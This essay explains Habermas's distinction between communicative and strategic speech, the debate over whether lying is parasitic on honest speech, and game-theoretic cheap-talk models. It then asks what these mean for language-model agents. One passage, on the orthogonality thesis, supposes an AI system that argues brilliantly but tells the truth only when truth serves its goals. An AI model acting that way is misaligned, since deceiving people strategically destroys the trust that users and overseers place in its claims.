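# Communicative and strategic rationality, and agents trained on human discourse

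## Two ways of using language, and a question about machines

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was a German philosopher and social theorist who built a theory of society on an analysis of everyday speech. He held that people use language in two basic ways: communicative action, in which a speaker tries to reach agreement with someone who remains free to say no, and strategic action, in which a speaker uses words to steer that person toward the speaker's own ends. He argued that the strategic use depends on the communicative one (the parasitism thesis). Many game theorists, who model people as choosing their best move given what others will do, see communication as strategic from the start. Michel Foucault and writers close to him see power at work in any exchange of reasons. Language models, computer systems that learn to write from vast amounts of human text, are a new case for this debate, which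 dates from the last century, because they have learned to use language without growing up among speakers.

### Acting on things and dealing with people

Habermas (1998), in *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, sorts actions by the actor's aim and by whether the action involves other people. An actor oriented toward success wants to bring about some state of the world and picks means that seem suitable. Someone who mends a leaking tap acts instrumentally, using means that work on a thing and are judged by their technical efficiency. A seller who names a high price because she expects the buyer to haggle acts strategically. Her action is judged by how well it influences another person who is also making decisions.

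In communicative action, people still pursue their own goals, but only on condition that they can first agree on what the situation is and fit their plans together. Agreement here means that each party accepts something as valid, for reasons. Force can produce compliance, and even the words "I agree", but the person who gave in cannot regard the outcome as an agreement. A shared mood doesn't count either, since a crowd can share a feeling without having agreed on anything. Communicative action requires someone to reach an understanding with, so the scheme has no communicative counterpart to mending the tap.

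The distinction is between influencing a person by offering them a claim to judge and influencing them in some other way. It doesn't depend on whether the speaker is selfish, though Habermas encourages that misreading when he writes of "egocentric calculations of success". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists several critics, including Joseph Heath and Uwe Steinhoff, who object that strategic agents need not be selfish and can cooperate stably. They seem to be right, since a negotiator for a famine charity may bluff for the sake of other people.

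Habermas also denies that he is doing psychology. Competent speakers already know in practice how to tell influencing someone from reaching an understanding with them, and he wants to spell out that knowledge.

### The professor's glass of water

A validity claim is a claim that a speaker raises with an utterance and that a hearer can challenge. Habermas counts three kinds: claims to truth, to normative rightness and to sincerity (his translators usually write "truthfulness"). In his example, a professor asks a seminar participant to bring her a glass of water. Even if the participant takes this as a real request and not as a bare order, he can turn it down in three ways.

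He can say, "You can't treat me like one of your employees," which disputes the rightness of the request, given how professors and students ought to deal with each other. He can say that she only wants to show him up in front of the others, which disputes her sincerity. Or he can point out that the nearest tap is too far away for him to get back before the session ends. This last refusal concerns truth because, although a request does not assert anything, the professor has wrongly assumed that there is water within reach.

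Most of the time nobody refuses, and the claims go unnoticed. Speakers rely on what Habermas calls the lifeworld, the shared and mostly unspoken background of knowledge, norms and skills. The participant who fetches the water has not checked anything. He relies on what Habermas describes as a warranty. By asking, the professor has undertaken to give good reasons if someone wants them. In Habermas's account, this undertaking lets speech coordinate action without threats or bribes.

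Sincerity, unlike the other two claims, can't be established by argument. The professor can defend the rightness of her request by citing a department custom, and she can point to a tap in the corridor to show that water is nearby. But she can show that she means what she says only by acting consistently with her words over time.

Truth and sincerity are separate claims, although whoever asserts something also presents herself as believing it. Habermas illustrates their connection with an example from the philosopher G. E. Moore: "It is raining now, but I don't believe that it is raining now." Both halves could be true, yet no one can sensibly assert them together. Philosophers call this clash between what a statement says and what making it presupposes a performative contradiction. Still, either claim can fail without the other. A murderer may confess in good faith and get the facts wrong.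 He may also lie about what he knows and accidentally say something true. A judge with enough evidence would fault the first statement as untrue and the second as insincere.

Habermas argues that there are exactly three claims because a hearer can always reject an utterance on these three grounds and on no others, but his case is thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Andreas Dorschel's reply that people also reject utterances for their volume or style, and concludes that the argument begs the question. Habermas considers relevance as another candidate but rejects it because it concerns a stretch of conversation more than a single utterance, and because some social occasions require people to repeat themselves. The list is best treated as a useful way to sort the most important challenges, and little in the dispute about machines depends on its being complete.

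When someone challenges a claim, the parties can end the conversation, turn to pressure or trickery, or argue the matter out. Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for argument in which people test a disputed claim by reasons alone, a demanding standard that he grants actual arguments meet only approximately. Other writers use the word for almost any organised body of talk.

### Warning a friend, delaying a guest

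Habermas borrowed a pair of terms from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin to separate the two uses of language more exactly. An illocutionary act is what a speaker does in saying something. For example, a man who tells a friend not to give up her job has warned her, and he succeeds in warning her once she understands the warning and accepts it as sound. A perlocutionary act is the effect a speaker produces by saying something. For example, a host might tell a long story late in the evening to keep a guest from leaving. The delay is not part of the story's meaning, and the guest could understand every word without suspecting the host's purpose.

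A rough test is whether the speaker can announce the aim with "hereby". One can say "I hereby warn you", but "I hereby delay you with this anecdote" would defeat its purpose. A speaker reveals an illocutionary aim by speaking, whereas the host has to hide his aim of delaying the guest. He also needs her to take the story as a story, or she would not stay to listen.

The host's trick is a mild case of concealed strategic action, which is strategic speech that works because the listener takes it to be sincere. Lying is the clearest case. Habermas also includes cases in which the speaker has also deceived herself and believes she is trying to reach an understanding, which he calls systematically distorted communication.

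Strategic speech can also be open. When a speaker makes a threat, the hearer knows what the speaker wants and what will follow if he refuses. Habermas compares two speakers who want someone to stop smoking. One simply imposes her will, with penalties or rewards in reserve. The other is a flight attendant who invokes the safety regulations. A passenger who resists the attendant can ask what the rule is and whether it is justified, and she owes him an answer. The first speaker gives her hearer nothing to dispute, so he can only give in or hold out.

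In 1981 Habermas defined communicative action as interaction in which everyone pursues only illocutionary aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is too strict, because people seldom talk only to be understood. A later formulation allows further effects if the speaker pursues the illocutionary aim without reservation and achieves the other effects through it. The man who warns his friend may well hope to make her uneasy, but he has not manipulated her if he means the warning and her unease comes from taking it seriously.

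### Why choosing means was not enough

Habermas came to these distinctions from a worry about reason. He grew up under the Nazi regime, served at the western front as a boy near the end of the war, and learned of the regime's crimes from broadcasts of the Nuremberg trials and films of the camps. Joseph Heath, a philosopher who has written widely on him, explains in Persuasion's *The Two Nightmares of Jürgen Habermas* that many of that generation were disturbed that officials had used record-keeping and cost calculations to organise mass murder, with great ingenuity about the means but no attempt to judge the end.

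Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, the leading figures of the Frankfurt School of social theory, concluded that reason as modern societies practise it had become an instrument of control, over nature and then over people. Habermas worked briefly as Adorno's assistant and shared much of their alarm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, he objected that their conclusion follows only if one mistakes instrumental reason for the whole of reason. This mistake is a particular problem for critics of society, because if reason can only find means to given ends, nobody can call an end unreasonable, and the critic's own protest becomes one more preference.

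Habermas was looking for a kind of reason that could examine ends and that ordinary people already exercised. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces the idea to his writings of the late 1960s, which separate "work", the efficient choice of means, from "interaction", in which people coordinate by shared norms. He complained that governments were turning questions about how to live into technical problems for experts, and so taking them out of public argument. But he had not yet explained why interaction should count as rational. In the 1970s he drew on speech-act theory, the study of utterances as actions that Austin had begun, to argue that interaction is rational because speakers who make claims are obliged to give reasons for them.

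Habermas published the full theory in 1981 as the two-volume *The Theory of Communicative Action*. He applied it to morality in essays of the 1980s and to law and democracy in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). In a 1996 essay answering a critic, he conceded that communicative rationality is one of three roots, alongside the rationality of knowing and the rationality of purposeful action. It does not stand above the other two, and each needs the others. Readers often miss this concession. He still refused to reduce communicative rationality to the choice of means.

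Habermas kept writing for newspapers almost until he died. *Jürgen Habermas* (Pensky, 2026) traces that public role from an attack on Martin Heidegger in 1953 to an essay on Europe in November 2025. Habermas died on 14 March 2026, a few months before his 97th birthday (Verovšek, *Habermas’s Gaza Misjudgment Does Not Doom His Legacy*, 2026).

### How a machine comes to speak and act

A language model learns language differently from a child. In pretraining, developers collect a very large body of text (books, web pages, forum threads, program code) and split it into short pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, billions or more. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers slightly to make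 that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

To predict the next line of a quarrel, a model has to learn a good deal about how people quarrel, and the same is true of proofs, apologies and sales talk. But training rewards the model for predicting the text accurately, whether or not the text is true, so when a document contains a lie, the model is rewarded for predicting the lie.

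After pretraining, a model continues texts of all kinds but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training shapes how it answers and acts. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They also have people, or other models working from written principles, compare its answers, and then adjust it toward those the judges prefer. On tasks with a checkable result, such as a program that must run, they reward success directly. Post-training can also reward honesty, to the extent that the judges prefer honest answers and can detect dishonest ones.

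To turn the model into an agent, developers place it inside a program that runs in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a web search or a command to edit a file. The program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next instruction. A language-model agent can pursue a task this way over many steps, and along the way it can ask a supplier for a discount or bargain with another agent. Some of its messages may be what economists call cheap talk, messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. An agent with a task also has something to gain from what its hearers believe, so the distinction between communicative and strategic speech begins to matter for it.

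In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which states that an agent could have almost any combination of intelligence and final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. The thesis covers which combinations are possible, not which ones a given way of training will produce. It allows for a system that argues brilliantly but pursues truth only when truth is useful to its goals.

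Habermas's work suggests the question of whether systems that gain their intelligence largely through language also gain, by mastering it, any commitment to the norms of honest argument. He called this mastery communicative competence, after Noam Chomsky's term for a speaker's grasp of grammar, and meant by it the practical ability to raise, understand, accept and contest validity claims. As he knew, good liars have this ability too, so the commitment cannot guarantee honesty. It would have to be weaker, perhaps an obligation to give reasons for a claim and to withdraw it when those reasons fail. A language model can produce the words people use to acknowledge such an obligation, but it is much less clear what would count as the model having one.

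## Habermas's case that strategic speech depends on communicative speech

According to the parasitism thesis, lying and every other strategic use of words depend on communicative use, which does not depend on them.

In 1981 Habermas wanted to explain how agreement coordinates what people do. His model was a simple exchange in which one person makes a claim and another answers yes or no. He admitted that this seems a poor model for speech in general, because people also use words to manipulate each other. He argued that the model holds only if speech aimed at understanding is the "original mode" and other speech depends on it. He thought Austin's distinction between illocutionary and perlocutionary acts was enough to prove this.

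### The argument of 1981

The argument has six steps.

1. Some speakers use words to produce an effect that is not part of what the words mean, like the host who tells a story to delay his guest.
2. They succeed only if the hearer understands the words. A guest who didn't know the language would fetch her coat.
3. Being understood and accepted is the aim of an illocutionary act.
4. So a speaker who wants an effect must use acts that are already fit for reaching understanding, and put them to work for a purpose of his own.
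5. Such acts don't always serve a further purpose, so one can explain what they are without mentioning anybody's success.
6. Therefore speech used for its effects is not an original mode of using language. It borrows from speech aimed at understanding.

Steinhoff (2009), in *The Philosophy of Jürgen Habermas*, a hostile book-length study, objects as early as step 2. He points out that angry shouting can frighten someone who doesn't speak the language, perhaps all the more because he doesn't. This exception is real but small, since a barking dog would have the same effect.

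Step 3 is the weaker point, because being understood differs from being accepted. A woman can understand a friend's warning and still ignore it. If the illocutionary aim is only to be understood, the argument shows that people who influence others through the meaning of words need words that others understand. Honest speakers need them too, so the argument doesn't establish which use is original. If the aim includes acceptance, step 4 makes a much more interesting claim, but one that is false of much strategic speech. In 1986 Habermas separated the two, calling understanding the narrower kind of illocutionary success and agreement the broader kind.

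Concealed strategic action gives him a better argument. In one of Habermas's examples, a general orders an attack to send his own troops into a trap. The soldiers must both understand the order and believe that he is giving it in earnest. Like the host with his story, he cannot admit his aim without defeating it. An honest general's soldiers could know exactly what he was doing and attack with no less confidence. A lie works only if the hearer takes it as sincere, and sincere statements have no matching need to be taken for lies. This asymmetry probably explains why the parasitism thesis is attractive.

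### Four meanings of "depends"

The thesis can mean at least four things. A used-car dealer speaks strategically when he falsely tells a buyer that the car has had one careful owner.

- **Conceptual dependence.** Nobody can explain what the dealer's lie is without mentioning sincere assertion, which the lie imitates. One can explain sincere assertion without mentioning lies.
- **Developmental dependence.** The dealer can lie only because he first learned to speak among people who mostly meant what they said.
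- **Case-by-case dependence.** On this occasion, the words work on this buyer only through a communicative act, or through something she takes for one.
- **Dependence across a population.** Buyers listen to dealers only because enough of what dealers tell them is true.

One of these kinds of dependence can hold without the others. A forged banknote depends conceptually on real money, yet a country could have more forged notes in circulation than real ones, and a forger could work from a photograph without ever having touched a real note. Habermas does not always say which version he means. His 1981 argument is mostly about single cases. His later remarks about borrowed meaning are conceptual, and in 1996 he adds the developmental claim that strategic speakers draw on a knowledge of language that they acquired in communicative settings.

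The developmental version of Habermas's argument rests on facts about how children learn to speak, but one of his own remarks about them poses a problem for it. In a 1986 note, he says that children first learn commands as simple imperatives that adults enforce with sanctions, and only later as imperatives backed by norms. Steinhoff replies that, if what is learned later depends on what is learned first, communicative demands depend on strategic ones.

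### The liar and the trusting listener

Steinhoff also attacks the case-by-case version where it looks strongest. A speaker who has run out of good arguments may carry on as though he had some. According to Habermas, he succeeds only by pretending to seek agreement without reservation. Steinhoff answers that the speaker succeeds because the audience believes he is arguing honestly, and a belief is not a use of language. Nobody has used language communicatively on this occasion, so the speaker has no communicative use to depend on. An honest speaker also needs her audience to believe she is arguing honestly, since people who take her for a fraud won't listen to her arguments.

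The objection is right about the single occasion. The dealer needs the buyer to trust him, but it doesn't matter whether any dealer has ever deserved her trust. The conceptual version of Habermas's claim still holds, because the buyer believes the dealer is speaking sincerely, and she could not believe this without some grasp of what sincere speech is. If she formed that belief by dealing with honest people, the lie also depends on their earlier communicative speech.

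Even if strategic speech does depend on communicative speech, that would not give communicative speech any authority over it. Steinhoff compares the case of a heart surgeon, who cannot operate unless other people anaesthetise the patient, disinfect the scalpels and mop the surgeon's forehead. The surgery's dependence on these tasks does not make them rank above it. The surgeon's purpose governs the helpers' work, and Habermas himself describes strategic speech in a similar way, with illocutionary acts serving someone's success.

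A surgeon depends on an anaesthetist without ranking below one, and this seems decisive against any inference from dependence to rank. Roman (2016) reaches the same conclusion in *Habermas, lecteur de J. L. Austin*, arguing that even if perlocutionary success required illocutionary success, strategic action would not therefore be a perversion of communicative action. The comparison doesn't challenge the dependence itself, since the surgeon can't operate without the anaesthetist. By 1996 Habermas no longer placed communicative rationality above the rationality of purposeful action, so the comparison counts mainly against his earlier theory.

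Steinhoff then argues that, by Habermas's own test, a conversation that starts with hints is parasitic on strategic speech. Habermas grants that people who see a situation very differently may have to begin with hints, letting each other draw conclusions until they have enough in common to talk directly. He describes these hints as subordinate to the aim of reaching understanding. But in 1981 he had called strategic speech parasitic because it subordinates one use of language to another.

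Habermas answers that hints within a cooperative conversation are not strategic actions, because everyone taking part still presupposes that they are trying to agree. He may be right, but the exchange shows that subordination is a poor test of priority, because speakers can use either communicative or strategic speech to serve the other.

The philosopher Erling Skjei raised a different worry in 1985, which Roman illustrates with a promise. A man promises to help a woman with repairs at her home, secretly hoping to seduce her, and he keeps his word. The promise meets all the conventions of promising, so only his hidden purpose makes it strategic. If the difference lies in what speakers intend, the preference for understanding seems to belong to certain speakers, or to Habermas, rather than to language itself.

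Habermas replied that an individual's choice does not change the structure of language, and that manipulation succeeds only because listeners expect sincerity. Roman finds this unconvincing. The reply seems to fall short, because an expectation of sincerity is a fact about listeners. Steinhoff made the same point about lies.

### Speakers with nothing to hide

The argument from lying covers only concealed strategic action, because open strategic action (the translators write "manifest") does not require the speaker to pretend to seek agreement. A bank robber who points a gun at a cashier and shouts "Hands up!" only needs her to understand him and believe that he may shoot.

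Bare commands, which are backed only by penalties or rewards, gave Habermas the most trouble. In 1981 he said that a hearer understands such an order, like the one in the smoking example, once he knows what would count as obeying it and why the speaker expects to get her way. Habermas called what the speaker makes here a claim to power. But he also counted these orders as illocutionary acts, which he said carry claims that a hearer can dispute, and several critics noticed the contradiction.

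The philosopher Ernst Tugendhat begins *Habermas on Communicative Action* (1985) by asking what Habermas means by "communicative action" and where such actions belong among actions in general. His best-known counterexample to Habermas, as Habermas retells it, concerns a foreigner who has just arrived in a town and hears a begging child say, "Give me some money." The foreigner seems to understand her as soon as he knows what giving her money would involve, even if he doesn't know whether local custom allows children to beg.

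Habermas answered that the foreigner must also grasp some norm that entitles the child to ask, even if it is only the norm of helping people in distress. He pointed out that the foreigner could dispute her right to ask by replying that nobody should be begging in this day and age. This reply does show that a request can raise a claim to rightness. But the foreigner might work out what the child wants first and wonder about her right to ask afterwards. And a norm as thin as "help people in distress" is available for almost any request, so the defence is hard to refute but explains little.

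Habermas conceded that he had been wrong to treat pure orders, backed only by power, as a separate class of speech act. He wrote that, as a sociologist, he should have known that power shades gradually into accepted authority. He now treated the robber's shout as an extreme case, intelligible because people know what an authorised order is.

Insults are a simpler counterexample. Someone who calls a stranger a stupid pig wants to hurt him, and would be surprised if the stranger replied, "Yes, I accept that." Steinhoff uses a ruder version of this example to show that speech can achieve its effect without being suited to producing agreement. The stranger does have to understand the words, but that supports only the weaker reading of the 1981 argument, which doesn't establish which use of language is original.

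Open seduction, in which the speaker isn't even hostile, contradicts the 1981 rule that a speaker must hide any aim beyond the illocutionary one. Steinhoff observes that a person may see that someone is trying to seduce them, and the attempt may still succeed. A man might praise a woman's eyes, for example, and she might know why he is doing it and enjoy the performance.

The literary theorist Jonathan Culler raised an objection based on cooperative speech. As Habermas reports it, Culler accused him of choosing examples that covertly build a moral ideal into the notion of reaching understanding. When Culler reads the manual for a word-processing program, he assumes that its statements are correct and that someone has checked them, but he sees no interesting sense in which he presupposes any individual's sincerity.

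Habermas replied that the contract of sale supplies a normative context that entitles the buyer to expect an accurate manual from the firm. This explains why the buyer may complain if the manual is wrong, but it doesn't identify the sincere individual that Culler failed to find. A reader can evidently rely on a text because it is accurate and someone answers for it, without thinking about what its writer felt or believed. Readers of machine-written text are often in the same position.

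### What Habermas gave up

The philosopher Allen Wood raised the objection that did most to change the theory. According to Habermas, Wood criticised the attempt to prove the priority of communicative speech from the contrast between illocutionary and perlocutionary acts. Habermas admitted that he had too quickly merged this contrast, which belongs to the theory of meaning, with the contrast between communicative and strategic action, which belongs to the theory of action.

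Habermas illustrates the repaired scheme with an example in his 1988 essay. A man asks a woman to give some money to an acquaintance, Y. She accepts the request, which commits her to giving Y the money, and she does so. The gift also pleases Y's wife. This effect is not part of the request's meaning, but the man could have mentioned it without doing any harm. Y then uses the money to prepare a burglary, which the man wanted from the start but kept quiet because he assumed that the woman would not approve. All three effects are perlocutionary in the new vocabulary, but only the hidden one makes the request strategic.

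This concession weakens Habermas's 1981 argument, which treated strategic speech as speech in pursuit of perlocutionary effects and used Austin's distinction to argue that it was parasitic on communicative speech. If honest speakers pursue such effects too, the distinction proves nothing about strategic speech in particular. Habermas came to rely instead on his theory of meaning, according to which nobody understands an utterance without knowing what sort of reasons could justify it.

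The same essay revises the account of threats. Suppose the woman knows about the burglary and refuses, and the man adds that otherwise he will tell the police how deeply she is involved. His words still look like a request, but he is no longer asking her to judge whether he has a right to the money. She might answer, "No, you have nothing you can use against me," which disputes his power but not his right to ask. Habermas describes such speech as weakened. It has lost its illocutionary force, and people can follow it only because they know the same sentences from occasions when speakers use them to reach understanding.

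The claim that open strategic speech borrows its meaning from communicative speech is much weaker than Habermas's original claim. A threat can be made without any accompanying communicative act, or any belief that there is one, so Habermas can no longer hold that each instance of open strategic speech depends on a communicative act. He can hold only that such speech depends on communicative speech conceptually or developmentally. Steinhoff adds that Habermas contradicts himself, since he writes in one place that insults and threats need a successful illocutionary act as their vehicle, and in another that threats have become independent and are not illocutionary acts at all. Steinhoff concludes that if threats are independent, they are not parasitic on communicative speech.

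That argument moves a little too quickly, because a speaker who uses words with a borrowed meaning still depends on the source of that meaning. But this dependence doesn't place him under any obligation. For example, a robber who learned the word "hands" from an affectionate mother has no duty to her to be honest when he shouts it in a bank.

In 1996 Habermas divided communicative action into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a speaker raises claims only to truth and sincerity. Habermas's example is a man who announces, "I will sign the contract tomorrow in Tokyo." A hearer can doubt that he means it, or point out that he could not reach Tokyo in time. She need not approve of the contract, only see why signing makes sense for him and therefore why she can count on him to do it.

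Strong communicative action adds the claim to rightness. If the man speaks as his company's representative, the hearer can object that he has no legal authority to sign. If someone demands money as a creditor, the other person can answer that he owes nothing. The parties then appeal to norms they both recognise, and they pursue their plans only within those norms. Both parties also accept a claim for the same reasons, whereas the man's reasons for flying to Tokyo only have to be good for him.

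In the weak form, people can act communicatively even while intent on their own success. Weak communicative action now differs from strategic action mainly in that the parties expect each other to renounce deception, which strategic action permits. An agent with any final goal could meet this standard by being honest about the facts and its plans. If strategic speech depended only on weak communicative speech, that dependence would not limit what speakers want.

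The new boundary also separates commands from threats in an odd way. Simple commands such as "Sit down" now count as weakly communicative, although Habermas says that the speaker relies on sanctions or rewards to make the hearer comply. A threat, which states the sanction, still counts as strategic because, he says, the purpose of deterring the hearer overshadows the announcement. But an honest threat gives the hearer more information than a curt order does, and she can challenge its truth and sincerity in the usual way. It is hard to see why stating the penalty openly should make the speech strategic.

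According to Habermas, parties whose dealings are fully strategic stop trusting each other's words and draw their own conclusions from what the other side signals. Without that trust, even strategic speakers can no longer use words to achieve their aims. His example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the proverbial shot across the bows of the Russian ships had to replace a spoken warning because only a signal of that kind could show that the Americans were serious.

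### How much lying listeners can bear

This last thought is the population version of the thesis, and simple arithmetic makes it more exact. Suppose that a hearer gains 1 by acting on a true message, loses 3 by acting on a false one, and gets 0 by ignoring it. She cannot tell the true messages from the false ones, but she knows from experience what share of them, *p*, is true. Acting on a message brings her on average

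*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3.

This is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.75. If 80 messages in 100 are true, she gains 80 and loses 60 by acting on all of them, so listening benefits her. If only 70 are true, she gains 70 and loses 90, so she stops listening and the liars can no longer deceive anyone.

So lying can become too common to work, and how common depends on the stakes. Hearers benefit from listening only if the share of true messages exceeds *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from a true message and *L* is the loss from a false one. With a gain of 9 and a loss of 1, the threshold is 10%, so hearers will sensibly keep listening to a source that misleads them almost nine times in ten. The population version therefore does not imply that most speech must be honest.

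It also does not limit what any one speaker can do. Suppose a town has 1,000 people who each send one message a day, and 800 of them always tell the truth. If one of the 800 starts lying permanently, the share of true messages falls from 80% to 79.9%, and everyone keeps listening. The new liar does depend on honest speech, but other people can supply all of it. Hearers could stop him only by finding out who he is and remembering it. If 50 of the 800 started lying, the share would fall to 75%, and hearers would no longer gain anything by listening.

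The arithmetic also requires only that enough messages be true, whatever people's reasons for sending them. Car dealers who describe their cars accurately because they fear an inspector keep buyers listening just as well as dealers who do so out of respect for their customers. A gang that always carries out its threats teaches a neighbourhood to believe what it says, even if no member has ever sought anyone's agreement. But sincere people who are usually mistaken don't raise the share of true messages, and hearers would be wise to ignore them.

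Purely strategic speakers could therefore keep language working, and still deceive each other with lies, if they had an incentive to tell the truth often enough. When messages are cheap talk, whether speakers have that incentive depends on how much their interests overlap with those of their hearers.

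## The game-theoretic case that communication is strategic

Game theorists begin with speakers who care only about getting the outcome they want, and ask when such speakers would tell each other anything true. They look for an equilibrium, a set of plans, one per person, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own plan. If meaning and honesty can arise in equilibrium among such speakers, a theorist can explain both without assuming a separate kind of action aimed at understanding.

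### Lanterns in a church tower

Words seem to have their meanings by convention, but people would already need a language to agree on the convention. In 1969 the American philosopher David Lewis answered this old puzzle by arguing that people don't need an agreement if each of them has reason to go along with what the others do.

One of his examples comes from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church watches for British troops, who may come by land or by sea, and hangs one lantern or two in the tower. Paul Revere can see the lanterns but not the troops, and he rides out to warn people of an attack by land or by sea. There are two states, two signals and two acts, and both men want the act to fit the state.

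The sexton has four possible plans. He can hang one lantern for land and two for sea, do the reverse, always hang one, or always hang two. Revere also has four, since he can read the lanterns either way round, or ignore them and always warn of land or always warn of sea. That makes 16 combinations. If the two routes are equally likely, two combinations always produce the right warning, two always produce the wrong one, and the other twelve are right half the time.

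In each of the two combinations that always succeed, neither man could do better by changing his plan alone. Lewis called such a combination a signalling system. One lantern means "by land" because the two men are using one of these systems, though the reverse, in which one lantern means "by sea", would have worked just as well. The sexton doesn't need to respect truth, because a false signal would defeat his own purpose. In the critical study *Game Theory, Cheap Talk and Post-Truth Politics*, Amadae (2018) writes that for Lewis and the game theorists who followed him, people signal truthfully when their interests align and deceive when they calculate that false information will serve them better.

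A signalling code can arise without anyone planning it. Suppose that in a large population 60% of senders hang one lantern for land and 40% do the reverse. Receivers who read one lantern as land are right 60% of the time, and those who read it as sea are right 40% of the time. People who copy successful neighbours will therefore tend to adopt the majority reading, which makes the majority code more rewarding for senders too. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how signals evolve, finds that in the simplest game, with two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a signalling system. In *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues had people play such games. Small groups quickly developed conventions, though less reliably when there were more than two states or when some states were more likely than others.

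### An adviser on commission

The sexton and Revere want exactly the same thing, but *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when a speaker's and a hearer's interests differ slightly.

Suppose an adviser knows what share of a client's savings belongs in the stock market. This share, *x*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The client chooses a share *a* and loses (*a* − *x*)², so he wants *a* to equal *x*. The adviser earns commission and would like him to invest somewhat more. She loses (*a* − *x* − *b*)², where *b* is her bias. Her loss does not depend directly on what she tells him. He cannot check what she says, but he knows her bias.

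With *b* = 0.1, exact honesty cannot last between these two. If the client believed whatever he heard, an adviser who saw 0.5 would say 0.6. A client who knew this would subtract 0.1, so the adviser would say 0.7, and so on.

Vaguer honesty can last. Suppose the adviser says "low" when *x* is below some cutoff *t* and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low", the client does best to choose the middle of the lower range, *t*/2. On hearing "high", he chooses (1 + *t*)/2. At the cutoff itself the adviser must be indifferent between the two words, or she would move it. So the investment she would like there, *t* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the client's two responses:

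*t* + *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = (2*t* + 1)/4.

This gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*. With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the client invests 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high". An adviser who sees 0.25 would like him to invest 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she says "low". If she sees 0.35, she would like 0.45, so she says "high". She tells the truth in both cases because the true message brings his investment closer to the amount she wants.

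Using more than two messages would require more cutoffs, and the same condition must hold at each one. If the ranges below and above a cutoff *t* have widths *v* and *w*, the client's responses are *t* − *v*/2 and *t* + *w*/2. Their midpoint, *t* + (*w* − *v*)/4, must equal *t* + *b*, so each range has to be 4*b* wider than the one below it. At a bias of *b* = 0.1, three ranges would have widths *w*, *w* + 0.4 and *w* + 0.8, which add up to 3*w* + 1.2. The widths must add up to 1, so *w* would have to be negative, which means this adviser can use at most two messages.

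In general, *N* ranges are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1, so a bias of 0.01 allows at most seven. Two ranges require a bias below 0.25, and from 0.25 upward the adviser's words carry no information.

Both parties pay for this. Averaging over all values of *x*, the losses at a bias of 0.1 are as follows.

| What the adviser conveys | Client's average loss | Adviser's average loss |
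|---|---|---|
| The exact truth, which the client believes | 0 | 0.010 |
| "Low" or "high" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |

The adviser would do better if she could commit to telling the exact truth, so before she learns *x* she has a selfish reason to want that commitment. Once she knows *x*, she has a selfish reason to break it, and cheap talk can't hold her to it. Habermas's warranty, the speaker's promise to stand behind her claim, would solve this problem if something made her honour it.

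### Why babbling is always possible

If the adviser picks her words at random, the client learns nothing from them and does best to invest 0.5 whatever he hears. If he does that, she gains nothing by choosing her words more carefully. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, which economists call babbling. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which matches the vocabulary of game theory to that of machine learning, describes it as a channel that the agents ignore.

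Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, including zero. Even the sexton and Revere could be stuck in it, with the sexton always hanging one lantern and Revere always warning of a land attack. More generally, the Crawford–Sobel model has an equilibrium for every number of ranges from one to the maximum, according to lecture slides from Columbia University. The parties could also swap the words "low" and "high" throughout and do equally well. The mathematics doesn't determine which of these equilibria people will reach.

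It also leaves successful lying hard to explain. In equilibrium the client knows the adviser's bias and allows for it, so on average she never gets him to invest more than he should. Van Rooij and de Jaegher, in *Argumentation with (bounded) rational agents*, point out that on the standard theory manipulation is useless because hearers will see through it, yet people attempt it all the time. They ask which assumptions to give up. One could suppose that some hearers trust too much, or that some speakers are honest for reasons outside the game.

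Another repair is to make lying costly in itself. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* does this and finds that speakers exaggerate, but that hearers can learn more than they could from cheap talk. This repair creates a problem for the strategic view, because lying can only be costly in itself if a sentence already has a meaning for the speaker to violate. In the Crawford–Sobel model, "high" means only what the client can infer from it, so the adviser cannot lie with it. To describe lies, a theorist has to bring in a meaning that this particular pair's incentives did not create. That gives some support to the conceptual version of the parasitism thesis, though David Lewis would reply that the meaning is an older equilibrium in a larger population.

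### Two replies from Habermas's side

In a 1993 article, *Is Talk Really Cheap?*, the political scientist James Johnson argued that strategic reason cannot coordinate people by itself, because it leaves them with several equilibria and no way to choose among them. Validity claims could provide a way, he argued, because if speakers take on an obligation to give reasons for what they say, their words can direct everyone to the same equilibrium. Johnson wanted critical theory and rational choice theory to learn from each other. The political theorist John Dryzek wanted the same, according to *It's a Very Long Way From Frankfurt to Virginia and Rochester*, a talk on both proposals.

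Johnson seems right about the gap, but precedent can also fill it by picking an equilibrium, and so can the copying of successful neighbours. A claim to sincerity is also just another message, so a client who ignores the adviser's words will ignore an assurance that they are sincere. The claim helps only once hearers treat it as binding, and why they would do so still needs explaining.

Johnson also faulted Habermas for equating strategic action with pure conflict, and this is the stronger part of his article. Habermas wrote that parties whose dealings are fully strategic stop trusting each other's words. The adviser and her client are strategic throughout, yet at a bias of 0.1 the client still benefits from acting on what she tells him. The breakdown that Habermas treats as general begins only when the bias reaches 0.25.

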